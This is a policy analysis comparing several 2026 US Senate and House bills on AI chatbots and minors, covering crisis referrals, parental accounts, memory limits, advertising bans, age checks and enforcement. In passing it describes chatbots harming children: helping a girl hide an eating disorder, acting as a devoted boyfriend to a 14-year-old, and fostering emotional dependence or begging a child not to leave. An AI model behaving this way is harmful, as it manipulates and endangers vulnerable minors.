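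The CHATBOT Act's reasonable-efforts standard is weaker than a flat prohibition, but the SAFE KIDS Act doesn't contain a flat prohibition either, because its content rules apply only to companies that act knowingly or recklessly. A company that carelessly installed a poor filter might not be reckless, but it could still have failed to make reasonable efforts. The CHATBOT Act may therefore be easier to enforce on the subjects it covers.

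It covers far fewer subjects, though. A chatbot that taught a girl to hide an eating disorder would break the SAFE KIDS Act, but it wouldn't be helping with suicide or giving her obscene material. Obscenity is also a narrow legal category, so it probably wouldn't include a chatbot playing a devoted boyfriend to a 14-year-old. But the narrower rules are more likely to survive a court challenge, because they restrict much less lawful speech.

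The parental notification rule also has a gap. Cruz says companies would have to notify a parent when the child or teenager is "connected to a family account". Under the April text of the U.S. Senate bill, children under 13 must have such an account, but a teenager's parent can consent to an ordinary account instead. A company could then have the consent of a suicidal 15-year-old's parent and still not have to alert that parent. Congress could close the gap by requiring companies to alert parents who consented to an ordinary account as well.

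It is also unclear how often the CHATBOT Act would require the AI notice. The April text let parents set the interval. Two other bills have dropped the half-hourly reminder. The original GUARD Act required one, but the version the Judiciary Committee approved requires the notice only when a conversation begins. Markey's original bill required a notice at least every 30 minutes, according to Legisletter's *S. 4199*. His later version requires one at the start of each conversation and again when a minor returns to it after 24 hours. Dropping the half-hourly reminder is sensible because the evidence for frequent reminders is weak.

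### What Markey's bill does with children's data

Curtis's office is careful to say that the Youth AI Privacy Act "advanced" his priorities, not that it adopted them. Markey introduced that bill three months before the SAFE KIDS Act, and it already banned advertising to minors through chatbots, so he didn't take the ban from Curtis and Schiff. The overlap shows that senators had reached similar conclusions.

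Markey's August substitute, the U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), is clearer than the SAFE KIDS Act about paid recommendations. A chatbot couldn't recommend running shoes to a minor, for example, if a financial connection between its company and the seller materially affected the recommendation's weight or credibility. That would probably cover a commission. But the ban applies only to users the company knows are minors, so OpenAI could keep showing advertisements to most people who don't log in.

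Markey's substitute limits data use more strictly than the SAFE KIDS Act, which would let a company train its models on a child's conversations unless a parent switched this off. The substitute bans such training and gives parents no choice. But it lets companies use the data to find and address risks of harm, so they could probably use real conversations to improve crisis-detection software, which the SAFE KIDS Act would forbid.

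A separate ban on profiling has no such exception. The substitute defines profiling as processing data to classify a user's "personality and behavioral characteristics". A company could reasonably worry that marking a child as suicidal counts as profiling. A court would probably disagree, since the same bill allows companies to address risks, but an express exception would be better.

Markey's most unusual rule limits a chatbot's use of personal data from earlier sessions. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it could use only personal data collected during the current session to shape replies. A session would end 12 hours after the minor's last message, or after three days at most. A parent could allow a session of up to 30 days. One reason for the limit is that safeguards tend to weaken during long conversations, as tests of chatbots have also shown.

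This rule caused the main argument about chatbots at the markup. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* that Cruz wanted parents to be able to choose a longer memory because it could help with activities such as learning a language. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that unlimited memory would put children at risk. Both had a point, because a chatbot would teach French less well if it forgot a pupil's mistakes every three days, but would be more likely to become a child's confidant if it remembered the child's secrets for a year.

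The wording could also weaken existing safeguards. A user's age is personal data, and companies usually learn it when someone opens an account. Read literally, the rule could stop a company from telling its model in a later session that the user is 14, although published tests show that doing so prevents many failures. It could also stop a chatbot from considering Monday's suicidal message when it responds to the user on Friday. The bill allows companies to use a minor's messages to address risks, but that exception is in a different section, and Congress should repeat it here.

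The Youth AI Privacy Act's whistleblower protection fixes part of the problem in the SAFE KIDS Act. This protection doesn't list who may receive a report, so an engineer could go to a state attorney general or an outside auditor. State attorneys general could also sue a company that retaliated. But the engineer still couldn't sue under the bill to get her job back, and she would be protected only for reporting breaches of the Act, not for revealing dangers it doesn't address.

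Markey's substitute would have let parents sue companies and seek punitive damages. The committee removed that right and weakened some other provisions during markup, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which still supports the bill. The committee also adopted an amendment from Cruz, one from Ted Budd of North Carolina and two from Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, all Republicans.

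### What neither bill took up

The SAFE KIDS Act's system for checking companies includes risk assessments, a published child safety policy, a yearly audit, incident-reporting channels and a penalty of $1,000 per user. Markey's substitute, the April text of the CHATBOT Act and Curtis's list of provisions added in August all omit this system.

The most important rule that both bills drop is probably the one that treats users as children until the company has reason to believe otherwise. The bills instead apply when a company knows, or should have concluded from the circumstances, that a user is a minor. Both also say that companies don't have to check users' ages or collect new information about them.

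Suppose a chatbot has a million child users, 600,000 of whom gave a false adult birth date and left few other signs of their age. Under the two bills, the company might owe protections to only 400,000. Under the SAFE KIDS Act, software that missed 5% of the children would identify 950,000, but it would also restrict many adults. Under the knowledge standard, a company that already predicts ages, as OpenAI does, would have more duties than a rival that does not, because it would know about more of its young users.

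Without audits, the FTC would have to learn about failures from complaints, journalists, researchers or employees. But the SAFE KIDS Act's audit couldn't work well until Congress fixed the rules on paying auditors. California's audits should remain in force under either bill, since both allow stronger state laws, so the federal audit would have mattered most for chatbots that California's law doesn't cover.

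Losing the per-user penalty matters less, because both bills would let the FTC seek its ordinary penalties and, unlike the SAFE KIDS Act, would also let state attorneys general sue. States have readily sued OpenAI, so letting them enforce the law could produce more cases than a larger penalty that only the FTC can seek.

Much of the SAFE KIDS Act's list of manipulative behaviour is missing too. Markey's substitute bans rewards for frequent use, push alerts, typing bubbles and messages the minor didn't prompt. It also bans "any form of solicitation of engagement", which could cover a chatbot that begs a child not to leave, but also a tutor that asks whether a pupil wants to try another problem. Neither text has a rule against encouraging a child to keep secrets from parents, which is one of the behaviours the SAFE KIDS Act has the strongest case for restricting.

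The committee's approach to talking toys is also much more cautious. Within 180 days of becoming law, the SAFE KIDS Act would regulate toys that hold open-ended conversations. The toy bill, from Tammy Duckworth of Illinois, would order a study by the National Academies, which advise the government on science, and a joint plan from two federal agencies.

The other bills provide for more research than the SAFE KIDS Act. Markey's substitute would authorise $50 million a year for four years of research on how technologies including chatbots affect children's health and development, and would add questions about chatbots to national health surveys. The April text of the CHATBOT Act would require studies of companionship, flattery and the use of family accounts. The report on companionship and flattery would be due within one year, but researchers would have two years to start the study. Better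 evidence on harm would help Congress judge all these bills, although Congress would still have to provide the money for the research.

### The five bills compared

The entries for the CHATBOT Act combine its April text with the committee's August descriptions. The entries for the Youth AI Privacy Act follow Markey's substitute but omit the right to sue, which the committee removed.

| | SAFE KIDS Act | CHATBOT Act | GUARD Act | Youth AI Privacy Act | House KIDS Act |
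|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Nearly all conversational AI | Services that mainly provide a chatbot | Companions for the ban, all chatbots for notices | Chatbots that simulate personal interaction | Mainly online platforms and pornography sites |
| Ages | Under 18 | Under 13, and 13 to 17 | Under 18 | Under 18 | Minors |
| Main method | Design duties and audits | Parental accounts | Ban | Limits on data and design | Duties for platforms |
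| Age checks | Estimation for all users | Not required | Verification for companion users | Not required | For sexual material |
| Who can enforce it | FTC | FTC and states | Justice Department and states | FTC and states | States, among others |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive | Survive | Disputed, and revised in June |

The bills would also take effect at different times. The SAFE KIDS Act and the GUARD Act would give companies 180 days, and the CHATBOT Act would give them a year. Markey's substitute sets no date, so it would apply as soon as the president signed it, and few companies could rebuild a chatbot's memory that quickly.

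### A parent's account, a ban or a different business

Cruz and Schatz want parents to decide how children use chatbots. A company's default settings would be its most protective, and a parent with a family account could relax them. This flexibility is useful because a memory feature may help one child and harm another. But the approach relies heavily on parents, many of whom don't know that their child uses a chatbot. The bill has an unusual mix of supporters, including the American Federation of Teachers, the American Counseling Association and the conservative America First Policy Institute. EFF and the Reason Foundation oppose it, mainly because of its effects on privacy and free speech.

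The CHATBOT Act would also require companies to close the existing account of any known child without a family account and of any known teenager whose parent hadn't consented. The company would then have to delete the user's data, except for a copy it must offer for 90 days. Deleting the data protects privacy, but it could destroy conversations a family later needs as evidence.

Hawley argues for a ban because companion chatbots are built to form emotional bonds, so settings and notices leave the main danger in place. According to the findings in his Senate bill, companions can exploit children's developmental vulnerabilities. A ban doesn't depend on a parent's attention or require the company to decide which friendships are unhealthy. The Raines and Megan Garcia support the bill, which had 19 cosponsors from both parties by May.

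The GUARD Act would also burden adults. On the day it took effect, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until the user proved they were an adult. They could do this with an identity document, a bank record or an age signal based on one of those, among other methods. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill* reports that users would have to show such evidence every time they talked to a companion, but the amended text only requires companies to repeat the check "periodically".

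Critics also told The Record that the GUARD Act's broad language could keep children from using chatbots for homework. Limiting the ban to companions addresses much of that objection, but the amended bill defines companions so broadly that the ban might still cover ChatGPT. If it does, OpenAI would have to exclude teenagers from ChatGPT or stop it from discussing their feelings, even when they are in distress.

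The Office of Senator Edward Markey (2026) says his bill would curb the business incentives behind harmful designs. If a company can't advertise to minors, build profiles of them or train on their conversations, it gains less from keeping them talking, though subscriptions would still give it a reason to do so.

Privacy groups disagree about this bill. EPIC (2026) and more than a dozen partners urged the committee to approve it. EFF (2026) said that it and three other bills, the CHATBOT Act, KOSA and the SCREEN Act, would endanger the privacy and safety of all internet users. EFF has warned that the CHATBOT Act would push companies into checking ages, and Markey's bill uses the same knowledge standard. The Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology and seven partner organisations objected instead that the wider package left adults without enforceable federal rules on AI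 and personal data.

Mullin of EFF, in an article reprinted in Techdirt's *Kosa stories*, criticizes the House package for creating the same pressure to check ages. Mullin argues that the package combines several age-checking schemes with different standards, so many companies would find it safest to check everyone.

### One teenager under four Senate bills

Suppose a 16-year-old who gave his real age uses a general-purpose assistant for homework. Over several weeks, he starts telling it he wants to die. His mother has consented to the account but hasn't linked it to hers.

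Under the CHATBOT Act, the company would have to direct him to crisis resources. It wouldn't have to tell his mother, because he has no family account. The company would have to keep his account on the most protective settings for time, notifications and rewards, but the April text's controls on memory apply only to family accounts.

Under the GUARD Act, the company would have to shut him out if the assistant counted as a companion, and he might then look for help elsewhere or find a less careful app. If it didn't count as one, he could keep using it. The company could be fined up to $250,000 if it knew, or recklessly ignored, that the chatbot induced minors to kill themselves, but the bill doesn't require the company to refer him to help.

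The Youth AI Privacy Act would probably make the chatbot less absorbing. It couldn't send him push alerts, and it could keep its memory of him for three days at most. Markey's substitute has no crisis procedure, so the chatbot wouldn't have to suggest a helpline, and each new session could begin without a record of his earlier messages.

The SAFE KIDS Act would do the most to help him during the conversation. The company would have to support him, refer him to help and consider clinical best practices if he kept expressing suicidal thoughts. It wouldn't have to alert his mother either, since they have no linked accounts. No bill gives him all the protections he might need, but several could work together. For example, the SAFE KIDS Act's crisis alerts would reach many more families if combined with the CHATBOT Act's required contact with parents.

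### The last weeks of this Congress

After the August markup, Cruz planned to seek votes in the full Senate and continue talks with the House. The Senate passed an earlier version of KOSA 91 to 3 in the previous Congress, but it stalled in the House. The chatbot bills are less divisive, but supporters may want to pass them in the same package as KOSA, which would tie them to the argument over the duty of care.

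According to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026), the White House was negotiating in June to support KOSA, federal age verification and a bill against unauthorised AI copies of people in return for blocking state AI laws. All four Senate chatbot bills would leave stronger state laws in place, so such a trade could remove the protection those bills give to California's audits.

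Lawmakers still hadn't agreed on the competing bills by 9 October, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, hoped a compromise package after the midterm elections would include a minimum age for social media, which would give negotiators another difficult subject to settle. None of the five bills appears to have become law, and this Congress has about four weeks left.

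Leaders could still pass a year-end package by attaching stalled bills to defence or spending legislation that Congress has to pass, which would avoid a separate fight for time in the Senate. They would first have to choose among overlapping rules. For example, they could combine the CHATBOT Act's family accounts with Markey's advertising ban, but would need to decide whether a parent or the law should control a chatbot's memory.

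If the bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the House's 267 votes, the Judiciary Committee's 22 and the August markup will have no further formal effect. Sponsors could still reuse the amended texts, which would save months of drafting. Curtis's and Schiff's terms both run until January 2031, so neither would have to find a new partner.

Democrats won the November midterms and will control both chambers and their committees. Cantwell is next in line to chair the Commerce Committee, where she has argued for tougher duties on social media companies and against unlimited chatbot memory. Schiff will be in the majority and Curtis in the minority. The change in control could make the provisions that the August markup left out, including audits and parents' right to sue, more likely to pass.

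It also changes the bargaining before January. Republicans have a reason to settle now, while Cruz and Guthrie still control the committees. Democrats who want stronger rules have a reason to wait, but waiting would delay any protection and risk another stalemate. Even in the new Congress, they would need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and President Trump could veto the bill.
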